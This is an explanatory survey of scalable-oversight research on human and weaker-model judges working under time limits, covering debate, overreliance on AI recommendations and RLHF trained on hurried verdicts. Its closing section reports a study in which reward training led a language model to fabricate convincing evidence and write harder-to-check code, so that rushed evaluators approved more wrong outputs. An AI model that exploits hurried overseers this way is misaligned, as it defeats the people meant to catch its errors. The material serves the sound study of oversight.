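# Scalable oversight when the supervisor has little time: what is known about human and weaker-model judges working under deadlines

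## What it means to supervise an AI system under a time limit

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research about supervising AI systems whose work is too hard, too long or too plentiful for people to check directly. In a typical case with a time limit, a reviewer has three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long story is right. She has the story and a short argument from a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) for the answer it has picked. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave this task to 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and paid them $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The stories come from a reading test called QuALITY and run to about 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, according to Bowman, Hyun and colleagues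 (2022) in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. At that pace, the reviewer can read between a tenth and a fifth of the story in three minutes, and less if she spends time on the model's argument.

The reviewer is the judge, meaning the person or model whose verdict on an AI system's output counts as the supervision. In the experiment, three to five other readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answer to each question, so the researchers could tell when a judge was wrong. Outside an experiment, there is usually no answer key to check the judge's hurried verdict against.

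Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and illustrated it with a fictional office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot would be scored on how happy the user was after inspecting the result for a few hours. Users can't spend that long on every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. A robot can pass those checks by hiding a mess. They proposed giving the robot its true score on a small fraction of attempts and having it learn which quick checks predict that score. As a first experiment, they suggested simple control tasks with the reward given on a random 10% of attempts. The problem can arise even when the robot is no more capable than the user, who could judge the office well with enough time.

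By 2022 the emphasis had moved from supervisors' lack of time to their lack of ability. Bowman and colleagues defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task needs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents both the earlier definition and this one. Its authors know of no literature on stretching human oversight over large volumes of AI output, and of no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight procedures in production. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also includes both problems, listing the cost of frequent human evaluation separately from the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour. Scalable oversight can be defined broadly enough to cover both, as methods for supervising AI systems effectively when the supervisor has less time, knowledge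 or ability than direct checking would need.

### Time limit, capacity and delay

A supervisor's lack of time can refer to three things. The *time limit* is the longest a judge may spend on one verdict. *Reviewer capacity* is the total judging time available in a period, shared among all the items that need a verdict. *Response delay* is the time between an output or action and the moment a verdict on it takes effect. Any one of these can constrain supervision even when the other two do not.

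Suppose the reviewer has only one answer to judge all afternoon and nobody will act on it until next week. She has time to spare and delay would do no harm, but if the software closes the case after three minutes, she still judges a story she has mostly not read. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, a five-minute timer submitted whatever answer the participant had selected when it ran out. Experimenters have a reason to impose such a limit, discussed later, but an employer would have little reason to impose one on an idle reviewer.

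A reviewer with no time limit per answer but a fixed number of hours in total will judge some answers well and leave the rest unread if there are too many. Wen and colleagues, for example, needed verdicts on the answers that each of at least two versions of a model gave to 250 questions, which meant at least 500 verdicts. At three minutes each, 500 verdicts take 25 hours. If the judges had read each story through first, the same 500 would have taken 125 to 250 hours, while the whole study, including a separate programming task, used 150. A manager who is short of reviewing hours may divide the hours available by the number of answers and set the result as a time limit for each one.

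*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that limited oversight capacity will be a constraint even if researchers work out how to judge any single action. Checking every action of a very powerful model would cost too much, and checking only a few would show how it behaves on average but could miss rare, serious failures. The paper proposes using cheaper AI judges for most of the checking, but acknowledges that they will be less accurate than careful oversight and typically weaker than the systems they oversee.

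Delay is easier to see with a supply contract than with a story. Suppose an AI system decides that the contract permits an early payment and will send the money at noon unless someone stops it. The reviewer comes back from lunch at one, takes as long as she likes, and correctly finds that the system misread the contract. She had no time limit and no queue, but the money has gone. Amodei and colleagues describe the same problem for robots that learn by trial and error, noting that a robot that asks a person before a risky action needs something safe to do while it waits. They also mention that such a robot may take too many actions for people to check, which is a capacity problem and would remain even if every answer came back instantly.

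How much a delay matters depends on what the verdict is for. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, distinguish oversight as a training method from oversight as a check on a model in use. A verdict that is only used to train the next model can usually arrive an hour late without causing problems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar distinction for organisations. Their real-time overseers halt or override single outputs before harm occurs, while their systemic overseers look at aggregate behaviour, sometimes over weeks, and retrain or redesign the system.

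### Four methods and what each asks of the judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that the others are meant to extend or replace. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it in three steps. People evaluate a model's outputs; a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their verdicts; and further training pushes the original model towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The judge reads one output, or often two side by side, and decides without help whether it is good or which of the two is better. The reward model then applies what it learned from her, including any mistakes she made because she was in a hurry, to outputs that no person will read.

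In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them after reading the exchange instead of the full material. The method relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one successfully. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested a version about short stories, mostly with human debaters. Each speech was limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quoted word for word from the story. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to hear more. Sessions averaged about 1,000 words, a fifth of the length of a typical story. To see what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system tries to convince the judge of an answer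 that may be wrong.

Amplification, another proposal from 2018, has a person answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones that copies of a model answer. Developers then train a new model to imitate the result. For the reading question, the person might ask one copy what happens in each part of the story and another whether a certain character knew about the theft. She reads the short replies and never needs to read the story. She has to decide how to divide the question, which replies to believe, and what answer they support together.

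Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, still has the judge evaluate the output but gives her an assistant. Models trained on human feedback help people evaluate the next, harder task, and those evaluations train the next model. In the reading case, the judge would see the answer together with, say, three passages that an assistant model selected as evidence against it, and decide whether to accept the answer. As Bowman and colleagues describe this family of methods, people also supervise the assistant by the same means, so the judge sometimes evaluates the assistant's remarks instead.

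### Hurried people as stand-ins for outmatched ones

Most experiments on these methods were designed to study how well people can oversee a system more able than they are, rather than how deadlines affect them. Oversight of a more able system is hard to test. When Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022, no system broadly exceeded human abilities. Better systems solve that problem, but researchers still can't tell whether a judge found the right answer if nobody can work out what it is.

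Researchers usually study scalable oversight with a design called *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the experts mark the result only at the end. A time limit is an easy way to create the non-experts. In Bowman and colleagues' study, the experts were readers who had finished the story, while the participants could understand it but had only five minutes. Without help, the participants got 48.6% of four-option questions right, against a published estimate of 93.5% for people with no time limit.

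Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, allowed judges 90 seconds with the passage so that the judges could not simply read it and find the answer. They conceded that the limit made the task more artificial than they would have liked. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), instead set a five-minute limit to give judges enough time for the material. This limit was based on the times of the better judges in a pilot. Three quarters of their responses to the opening arguments came within 101 seconds, and three quarters of those made with the passage in view came within 195 seconds, which adds up to just under five minutes.

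Michael and colleagues went further and hid the story from the judge altogether. In 91% of their debates the judge's opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%, so the judges really did start from ignorance. But hiding the text does not remove time from the design. At 500 quoted characters a round, from stories averaging 27,700, about 55 rounds would put the entire story in front of the judge and the experts' advantage would be gone. The researchers therefore put a price on continuing. A judge's score was

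log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*,

where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* the number of times the judge chose to go on. For someone who has 80% on the correct answer, another round pays only if it lifts that figure to about 83%. This is a charge for time, with no deadline anywhere.

Casper and colleagues point out that a person who has full access to the information, but not the time or attention to use it, in effect cannot see all of it. A hurried reader is therefore a fair model of a supervisor who lacks facts that the AI system has.

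A judge working under a time limit is a better model of a supervisor who is short of time than of one who lacks the ability to understand the material. In Bowman and colleagues' reading task, one of the five participants scored 89% unaided within the five-minute limit. The researchers excluded this participant from the results because sandwiching needs people who lack something the task requires. They could not fully rule out cheating, but thought a talent for speed-reading was more likely. So the other four mostly lacked time. By contrast, more time may not help a reviewer who has read every line of a mathematical proof and cannot follow it. In their survey, Casper and colleagues class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and the inability to evaluate hard tasks as fundamental, since it can persist even with perfect information and extended time. Their example is a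 study by William Saunders and colleagues in which people checking machine-written summaries missed more than half of the critical errors despite having no time limit. Casper and colleagues add that the boundary between tractable and fundamental problems is soft.

Using hurried readers to stand in for outmatched supervisors can mislead in either direction. A method that helps hurried readers does so by bringing them relevant evidence faster. They can understand that evidence once they have it, but an outmatched supervisor might not. A method may also fail because hurried readers don't have time to read the arguments and critiques it produces, which an outmatched supervisor with a free week could study properly.

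Researchers can also weaken the judge in other ways. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator to the AI systems being supervised but not to the model judging them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid nothing from the judges but chose less capable ones: people without expertise in the subject, and models that score below the debaters on standard tests. They argue that this captures a broader gap than missing information does, including a gap in persuasive skill, but they acknowledge that test scores measure it only roughly.

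Experiments that use hurried judges as stand-ins for other kinds of supervisors still provide evidence about judging under a deadline, but little evidence about how much the deadline itself contributes to errors. Wen and colleagues took their three-minute limit from earlier studies, kept it fixed throughout, and acknowledge that they did not compare more and less capable evaluators. Their results therefore can't show how much of the error rate was due to the time limit and how much to the evaluators' ability.

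## How a deadline changes human judgement

To measure how much of a judge's error comes from time pressure, experimenters have to vary the time allowed and keep everything else the same. Only a few have done this, mostly with puzzles and online volunteers or paid crowd workers. Fields such as patent examination, discussed later with queues, provide better evidence about deadlines in ordinary work.

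### Accuracy as a function of time

Suppose a judge has to choose between two answers and gathers evidence as she reads. Each second adds, on average, a little evidence for the right answer. It also adds noise, because a sentence may point the wrong way or she may misread it. After *t* seconds her total evidence follows a normal distribution with mean μ*t* and standard deviation σ√*t*. The mean grows faster than the spread because random errors partly cancel. When the time runs out, she picks whichever answer the evidence favours. Her probability of being right is

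Φ(μ*t* / σ√*t*) = Φ(*k*√*t*), with *k* = μ/σ,

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The constant *k* expresses how informative the material is for this particular judge.

With no time, the judge guesses and is right half the time. If *k* = 0.1 per square-root second, her accuracy is about 69% after 25 seconds, 84% after 100 seconds and 98% after 400 seconds. The 75 seconds between the first two deadlines add 15 percentage points, and the next 300 seconds add slightly less. Halving the limit from 100 seconds to 50 lowers her accuracy by about 8 points, while halving it from 400 to 200 lowers it by under 6.

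Psychologists built models of this kind for choices that take about a second, such as deciding which way a cloud of dots is drifting. The dots supply evidence at a steady rate, but the deciding clause of a contract may be on page 12, and a reader who stops at page 10 would then gain almost nothing. So the formula shows only one possible shape for the curve.

Questions also differ in difficulty. A second judge might find half of the questions easy (*k* = 0.2) and have to guess on the rest (*k* = 0). Her average accuracy is 67% at 25 seconds, close to the first judge's 69%, but it is only 74% at 100 seconds and can never exceed 75%. Testing both judges at 25 seconds would not show which would benefit more from a longer deadline.

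### Forty-five seconds with a long story

QuALITY, the reading test used in several of the experiments in the previous section, includes a comparison of people with and without a time limit on reading. Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues released it in 2022. People who had read a whole story wrote four-option questions about it, and two other groups answered them. One group could read for as long as they liked, while the other could open the story for only 45 seconds, enough to skim a few paragraphs or search for a name.

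The untimed readers got 93.5% of the questions right, while the timed readers could answer only about half. Pang and colleagues used this gap to define a HARD subset of questions that untimed readers could answer but most of the timed readers got wrong. The untimed readers still scored 89.1% on this subset, so its questions are hard mostly because of the time limit.

However, this sorting is rough because only five timed readers answered each question. If five people guess at random among four options, there is about a one in ten chance that most of them will be right. Some questions therefore count as easy because of lucky guesses, and others are in the HARD subset because the five readers happened to skim the wrong pages. A new group of timed readers would probably do somewhat better on the HARD questions than the original group did.

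Comparing one deadline with unlimited time also shows little about how performance changes as the limit varies. With five minutes, Bowman and colleagues' participants seem to have done no better than these readers did in 45 seconds. But the two studies used different people and probably a different selection of questions, so comparing their results doesn't reliably show the effect of extra time. Parrish and colleagues compared limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds directly, as preparation for a debate experiment discussed later.

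### The same question at several speeds

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) used a cleaner design, in which the same person answered the same question again after more time. In the estimation task, participants gave a probability that some quantity was below a stated figure, for instance that a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They had 15 seconds for a first judgement, then 60 more to revise it, then another 180, and could not look anything up. In the fact-checking task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. They could search the web, and the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. About 600 volunteers took part in each task, and together they gave about 26,500 judgements.

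Slow verdicts were more accurate than quick ones on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. They measured accuracy by squared error, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so their report doesn't give the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

An earlier pilot tested different participants, paid crowd workers, under four deadlines, from 5 to 320 seconds for estimation and from 20 to 540 seconds for fact-checking. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* reports that accuracy rose from 59% at the shortest deadline to 79% at the longest for estimation, and from 56% to 65% for fact-checking. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 51% and 52%, respectively. His slides label these figures the "mean" of the quickest and slowest judgements, which could refer to the average accuracy of individuals or to the accuracy of their pooled answers,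 which would usually be higher.

These percentages allow a rough check of the accuracy-time formula. For estimation, an accuracy of 59% at 5 seconds implies a *k* of almost exactly 0.1. The formula then predicts 97% at 320 seconds, but accuracy in the pilot was 79%. For fact-checking, it predicts 78% at 540 seconds, but actual accuracy was 65%. Part of the shortfall may come from people who stopped early, since most participants used much less than the time on offer. The formula predicts the observed accuracies at about 63 seconds for estimation and 130 seconds for fact-checking, which may be closer to the time people really spent. The rest of the shortfall could come from questions that no amount of extra time would have helped them answer, as with the second judge above.

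The pilot also found that confidence can grow faster than accuracy. On estimation questions, most people said 50% at the 5-second deadline and either 0% or 100% by the end. Squared error, which weights confident mistakes heavily, tended to fall with time in the estimation task, though only among the more accurate participants, and tended to rise in the fact-checking task. With nine minutes and a search engine, people were right more often but gave worse probabilities. If a supervisor's stated confidence determines which verdicts are reviewed, longer deadlines could make that selection less reliable.

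Both studies may understate the value of extra time. All participants gave a quick answer first, and people who have already committed to an answer may be slower to abandon it than people who come to the question fresh. In the pilot's fact-checking task, participants moved their estimates from one side of 50% to the other in 12% of cases in the second period, but in only 5% in the last.

The research organisation Ought worked with a group at Oxford, mainly to find out whether quick judgements could stand in for slow ones. Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains that a slow judgement on a hard question might take five hours of research, while a quick one takes almost no time. Ought hoped that an algorithm could learn to predict slow judgements from many quick ones and a few slow ones. Evans and colleagues simulated this by deleting slow judgements from the training data, leaving them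 in only 3% of cases in the harshest version. The algorithm then had to predict what a particular person would say about a particular question after the full time, usually without seeing that person's own quick answer.

Always predicting 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.138 on estimation and 0.137 on fact-checking. With no extra deletions, the best algorithm reduced these errors to 0.098 and 0.123, improvements of 29% and 10% over that baseline. In the harshest version, the best results were 0.112 and 0.127, improvements of 19% and 7%. Quick verdicts helped somewhat in predicting slow ones when both came from thinking about the same numbers, but were poor predictors when the slow verdict depended on what the person found on the web.

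Evans and colleagues call their dataset problematic. It had fewer than 2,500 questions per task, and they could not rule out that differences among the best two thirds of participants were due to noise rather than skill. They suggested choosing tasks that need more thought and research. The modest gap between fast and slow verdicts may therefore reflect these questions more than the effect of deadlines in general.

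### Hurrying a judge who has an AI recommendation

In all of these studies the judge worked alone. A supervisor of an AI system usually sees the system's answer before she gives her own verdict, so when time is short she can save effort by agreeing with it. Agreeing with a wrong recommendation is called *overreliance*.

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), online participants prescribed medicines to sick aliens. The screen showed each alien's symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to five medicines, so participants could find the answer by working through the rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5, and the others 0. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, with a short reason for each recommendation. On its own, the AI would score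 0.70 on average.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes each. Some had no AI help, some saw the AI's recommendation together with the puzzle, and some had to answer before seeing it and could then change their answer. A last group got a random mixture of the three. About half of the participants also saw two clocks, one counting down the 20 minutes and one giving 60 seconds for each alien. The second clock turned red at zero and kept running, but participants could still answer, so the experiment tested a recommended pace, which is milder than a hard cutoff. The overreliance figures count agreement with acceptable medicines as well as wrong ones, since either way a better answer was available.

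| Help given | Accuracy, no clocks → clocks | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Recommendation first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Random mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

Without help, people worked twice as fast under time pressure, and their accuracy fell by 15 points. The unaided groups were the smallest, and the drop is a little more than two standard errors, so its exact size is uncertain. People who saw the recommendation first sped up almost as much and their accuracy fell by only 3 points, but their overreliance rose by 18 points (p = 0.008).

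Under a deadline, people can follow bad advice much more often and still score nearly the same, because they also reject less good advice. Suppose an AI gives a judge 100 recommendations, 70 right and 30 wrong, and she must accept or reject each one. With plenty of time, she rejects 7 of the right ones and accepts 12 of the wrong ones, for a total of 19 mistakes. In a hurry, she rejects only 2 of the right ones but accepts 18 of the wrong ones, for a total of 20. Her overall accuracy barely changes, but 18 of her 20 mistakes now come from accepting the AI's wrong recommendations, up from 12 of 19.

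Something similar probably happened in the alien puzzles, where the half marks reduced the effect further. The AI fell short of the best medicine in 40% of puzzles, so 18 points more agreement in those puzzles amounts to about 7 puzzles in 100. If people mostly agreed with acceptable medicines that they would otherwise have improved on, they lost half a mark on each of those 7. That comes to between 3 and 4 points, close to the drop in the table.

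Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the recommendation first gives the best balance of speed and accuracy under time pressure. That is sensible for a doctor who wants to treat as many patients correctly as possible, but much less reassuring for supervision, because the supervisor is there to catch errors. If a system were wrong in 10 of 1,000 outputs and the overreliance rates from the experiment carried over, an unhurried judge would catch about six of the ten errors and a hurried one about four. Time pressure would lower the judge's overall accuracy by less than a fifth of a percentage point, so a manager who tracked only that figure would see no reason to give her more time.

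A second reviewer may not help much either if she is equally hurried and sees the same recommendation. Reviewers tend to make their own slips on different items, but if both accept the AI's errors, they make the same mistakes.

The evidence for the rise in overreliance is less solid than a p-value of 0.008 suggests, because an earlier experiment by the same team did not find it. In that study, 159 people each worked through four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in alternate blocks. When the recommendation was shown first, overreliance went from 0.51 to 0.56, which could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The researchers noticed that people kept working fast after the clocks were turned off, so they were still hurrying in the blocks without clocks. To avoid this, the larger experiment gave each person only one condition. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after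 seeing the data. If it is right, lifting a deadline for an afternoon may do little for reviewers who have spent weeks learning to work fast.

People also differed a good deal in how much they overrelied on recommendations. Those who overrelied in the first half of the session mostly did so in the second half too, but standard personality questionnaires hardly predicted who they would be. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, the heavier overreliers scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the recommendation first. An organisation might therefore require only the heavier overreliers to answer first, though it would have to plant some known errors to identify them.

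### Why agreement is quicker

Psychologists call the pull of a first number or suggestion *anchoring*. People start from it and adjust away, which takes effort, and they tend to stop too soon. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang et al., 2020) models this as a distortion of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence. To choose between two answers, the judge multiplies a ratio for her own evidence, one for the AI's recommendation and one for her prior opinion. Each ratio is raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the ratio its proper weight, and anchoring makes the recommendation's exponent greater than 1. If her own evidence favours rejection by 3 to 1 and the recommendation favours acceptance by 2 to 1, an unbiased judge with no prior opinion rejects. With an exponent of 2, the recommendation counts for 4 to 1, so she accepts.

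The accuracy-time model can represent an anchor as a head start. Suppose the judge with *k* = 0.1 receives a recommendation that weighs as much as 50 seconds of her own reading. When the recommendation is right, she is right 93% of the time at both 25 and 100 seconds. When it is wrong, she is right 31% of the time at 25 seconds and 69% at 100. These numbers are only an illustration, but in this example the shorter deadline reduces her accuracy only when the AI is wrong.

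Rastogi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked 47 crowd workers to predict whether students would pass a course. Participants first practised on 15 cases and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. The AI was much less accurate in the test, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct predictions in cases where they expected participants to know better. Each case stayed on the screen for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and participants could not move on early. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time at 10 seconds and 67% at 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time, whatever the deadline.

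This study is some of the most direct evidence that a few seconds matter, because each person worked at all four speeds in random order. But it is small, and the estimated effect of about one percentage point per second has a confidence interval of 0.1 to 1.8. Even at 25 seconds, people followed the AI in a third of their responses to the reversed predictions.

If time helps mainly where the AI is wrong, a supervisor with a fixed amount of time should spend it on those cases. She doesn't know which cases those are, but the AI may estimate its own confidence. Rastogi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy gives the minimum time to cases where the AI is confident and divides the remaining time among the others. The proof assumes that extra time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones, where it mainly gives the judge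 a chance to abandon a correct answer.

An experiment with 479 people tested a policy of allowing 25 seconds for cases where the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for cases where it had high confidence. Overall accuracy under this policy was 61.0%, compared with 61.5% for people who had about 18 seconds for every case and 61.1% for people who got long and short limits at random. When participants under the policy could also see whether the AI's confidence was high or low, accuracy was 61.9%, which was not significantly better. The benefit appeared only in cases where the AI was both wrong and unsure. Participants who saw its confidence got 43.8% of these right, compared with 36% to 38% in the other groups with AI help. No group saw the AI's confidence without the matching time limits, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing the confidence from the effect of the limits.

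The most worrying result is how much better people did without a recommendation. On those same cases, where the AI was wrong and unsure, they got 61.8% right in 25 seconds. People who had the same time and saw the recommendation, but had no information about the AI's confidence, got 37.5% right. More time reduced anchoring in the small experiment, but here it fell far short of offsetting the harm from seeing the wrong answer first.

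The policy can also backfire. Participants who got longer for some cases without being told why seem to have grown suspicious of the AI, and rejected more of its correct, confident predictions. Using the policy to supervise more capable systems is also risky because the AI's own confidence determines how long people look at each case. They would have only ten seconds to catch errors that the system makes confidently or has some reason to hide. In this task, extra time might not have helped with those errors anyway, since people working alone got only 29.8% of cases right when the AI was confidently wrong.

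### When the pressure falls

When a judge answers before seeing an AI's recommendation, a deadline can shorten either her time to study the case or her time to reconsider after the recommendation appears. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately. Cutting the study time affected people differently depending on the task, and did not consistently make them rely more on the AI. People mostly kept their first answers, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make the final decision.

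This fits with the other experiments if judges in a hurry tend to stick with whichever answer is already in place. It is quicker to agree with a recommendation that comes first, or to keep an answer already given, than to work out a new one. None of these studies was designed to test this explanation, and in Swaroop and colleagues' experiment overreliance rose slightly under time pressure even among people who answered before seeing the recommendation. Those people had a suggested 20 seconds to reconsider, and they were under time pressure both when first answering and when reconsidering.

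Asking for the judge's own answer first therefore seems to protect partly against the effects of a deadline, though it adds about 14 seconds per puzzle in the alien task. It protects wrong first answers as well as correct ones. A hurried first answer is more often wrong, and the AI may make the same mistake and so appear to confirm it. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), a study of AI advice in pathology, calls this false confirmation and suggests that time pressure, which is common in routine pathology, may make it worse.

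### Advice from a language model

In most of these experiments the AI gave one fixed recommendation per case, whereas a language model can be questioned and answers in fluent prose whether or not it is right. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* describes three experiments, with a total of 1,372 participants, in which people could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. These puzzles have an obvious answer that is wrong and a correct one that takes a moment's thought. The researchers randomly varied whether the assistant was accurate or faulty by giving it hidden instructions. Participants chose to consult it on more than half of the trials. In the first experiment, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher with an accurate assistant than with no assistant, and 15 points lower with a faulty one.

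The second experiment added time pressure. An accurate assistant made up for some of the accuracy people lost by hurrying, which agrees with the alien experiment. A faulty assistant lowered accuracy with or without the deadline, but this does not establish that people follow a faulty assistant more often when they hurry. In the third experiment, adding incentives and feedback did not remove the harm from a faulty assistant. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong, 2024) likewise found no uniform effect of time limits and financial incentives on how people take AI advice.

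Using the assistant also made participants more confident, even after it had misled them. A reviewer who has accepted a faulty answer in a hurry may therefore be especially unlikely to ask for more time to check it.

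## What happens when a model is trained on hurried judgements

When a judge wrongly approves an answer, the damage is usually limited to that answer. But if developers use her verdicts for RLHF, the reward model can repeat the mistake on answers she never sees.

### From a hurried verdict to a trained model

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards, or ways of scoring an output. R* measures what the developers really want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it typically takes one or more experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. R^human is the verdict developers can collect in practice, typically from one person working under a time limit. R^train is an automatic score derived from such verdicts, usually by a reward model, and is the only one of the three that training directly increases.

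Suppose a judge approves every output unless she finds an error within her time limit of *T* minutes, and she finds the error in a wrong output at a constant rate of λ per minute. If a share *p* of the outputs is correct, she approves a share

*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−λ*T*),

where the second term represents wrong outputs whose errors she did not find in time. Say half of the outputs are correct, an error takes her two minutes to find on average (λ = 0.5), and she has three minutes. She then approves 61% of the outputs. If training raises the share of correct outputs to 60%, approval rises to 69%. If training instead leaves correctness alone but makes errors five times slower to find, approval rises to 87%. With a limit of 30 minutes, the slower errors would raise approval only from 50% to 52%.

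Training makes high-scoring kinds of output more common, whether they score well because they are correct or because the judge ran out of time. This can happen without the model trying to deceive anyone.

Hurried judges make some mistakes consistently, and these don't cancel out over thousands of verdicts as random mistakes partly would. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model can learn to reward these traits as easily as it learns to reward correctness.

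Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes the problem mathematically. Reward models are commonly based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that a judge prefers one answer to another equal the difference between their scores. Xing replaces this difference with

η + βΔ,

where Δ is the difference in value that the judge would see after full deliberation, β is the attention that the comparison receives, and η is the pull of things like format and order. When β is close to zero, judges split almost evenly even if Δ is large. The reward model then treats a difference that judges had no time to find as if it were a difference that hardly mattered.

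Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most judges choose the better answer in each pair. Suppose 100 judges compare each pair of three answers. A is the best answer but is long and technical, so hurried judges prefer it to B only 52 times and to C only 55 times. B and C are short, and B is visibly better, so judges prefer B to C 88 times. A wins both of its comparisons but receives 107 votes in total, while B receives 136. When every pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their totals, so it puts B first. Xing constructs a similar case. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind would not correct the ranking.

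More verdicts can make up for less attention if the verdicts are noisy but not biased. Xing shows that the number needed to tell which of two answers is better is proportional to 1/β², so halving the attention, β, means collecting four times as many verdicts. Under the accuracy-time formula in the previous section, β grows roughly with the square root of the time allowed, at least while judges do little better than guessing. Four times as many verdicts, each taking a quarter of the time, would then carry about the same information. But extra verdicts can't make up for the lost time if the decisive evidence is on a page that nobody reaches, or if hurried judges all favour the better-formatted answer.

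Xing also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. No single set of scores fitted the votes, even after allowing for chance. Uneven attention could explain this, but so could differences in taste among the voters.

### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on a flawed R^train produces outputs that mislead people. For the reading task, they first trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model, to imitate the arguments from Michael and colleagues' debates. They then trained it further with either a task-specific reward model, trained on human verdicts on answers and arguments of this kind, or a general one, trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

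For programming, they used problems from APPS, which has an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. They didn't have enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that rewarded any program passing the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' later verdicts, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

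The 35 evaluators on the reading task had three minutes per question. Another ten evaluators, all students of computer science or electronic engineering, had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after this reward training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | False positive rate |
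|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a judge accepts as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up doing worse than if they had chosen between the two answers by tossing a coin.

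Before reward training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contained signs that they were wrong, such as defending one answer at the start and the other by the end. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one argument, the model made up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing.

The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, an evaluator could see the mistake in the earlier model's clearly organised program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests. The trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes evaluators looked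 for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

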